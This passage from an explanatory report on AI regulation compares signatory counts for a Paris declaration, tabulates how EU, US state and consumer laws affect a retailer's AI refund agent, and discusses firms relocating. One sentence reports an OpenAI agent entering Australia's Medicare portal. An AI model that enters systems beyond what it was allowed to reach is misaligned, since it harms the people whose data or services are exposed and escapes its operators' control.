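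The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories to the declaration. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and neither includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks force.

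| Rule | Who has the main duties | Effect on a retailer's refund agent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Developers, with some for deployers | None |
| EU transparency duties, since August 2026 | Developers and some deployers | Customers must know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| State laws on frontier models | Large developers | None directly |
| Connecticut's verification pilot | Companies that volunteer | None before July 2027 |
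| California's AB 316 | Defendants in cases over AI harm | The retailer can't argue that the agent acted on its own |
| Consumer-protection and contract law | All businesses | The retailer must not mislead customers and must keep its promises |
| The Paris Call | Governments and companies that signed | None |

None of these rules requires the refund agent to reach a particular reliability. The retailer mainly faces general laws that take effect after harm occurs and depend on someone noticing and complaining. Operators of medical or infrastructure systems must also follow their industry's rules, but the AI Act's accuracy duties won't apply for at least another year.

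The last common objection to strict rules is that they make firms move elsewhere. A retailer can't escape French consumer law by moving its servers, because the law protects customers in France. The AI Act likewise applies to foreign developers that sell systems in the EU. Firms can still refuse to offer a service there, in which case customers lose any benefit it would have brought. Developers can move training and testing more easily, and the harm from that work can cross borders, as it did when an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. The Paris declaration recognises the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage across borders but leaves each government to write the law.
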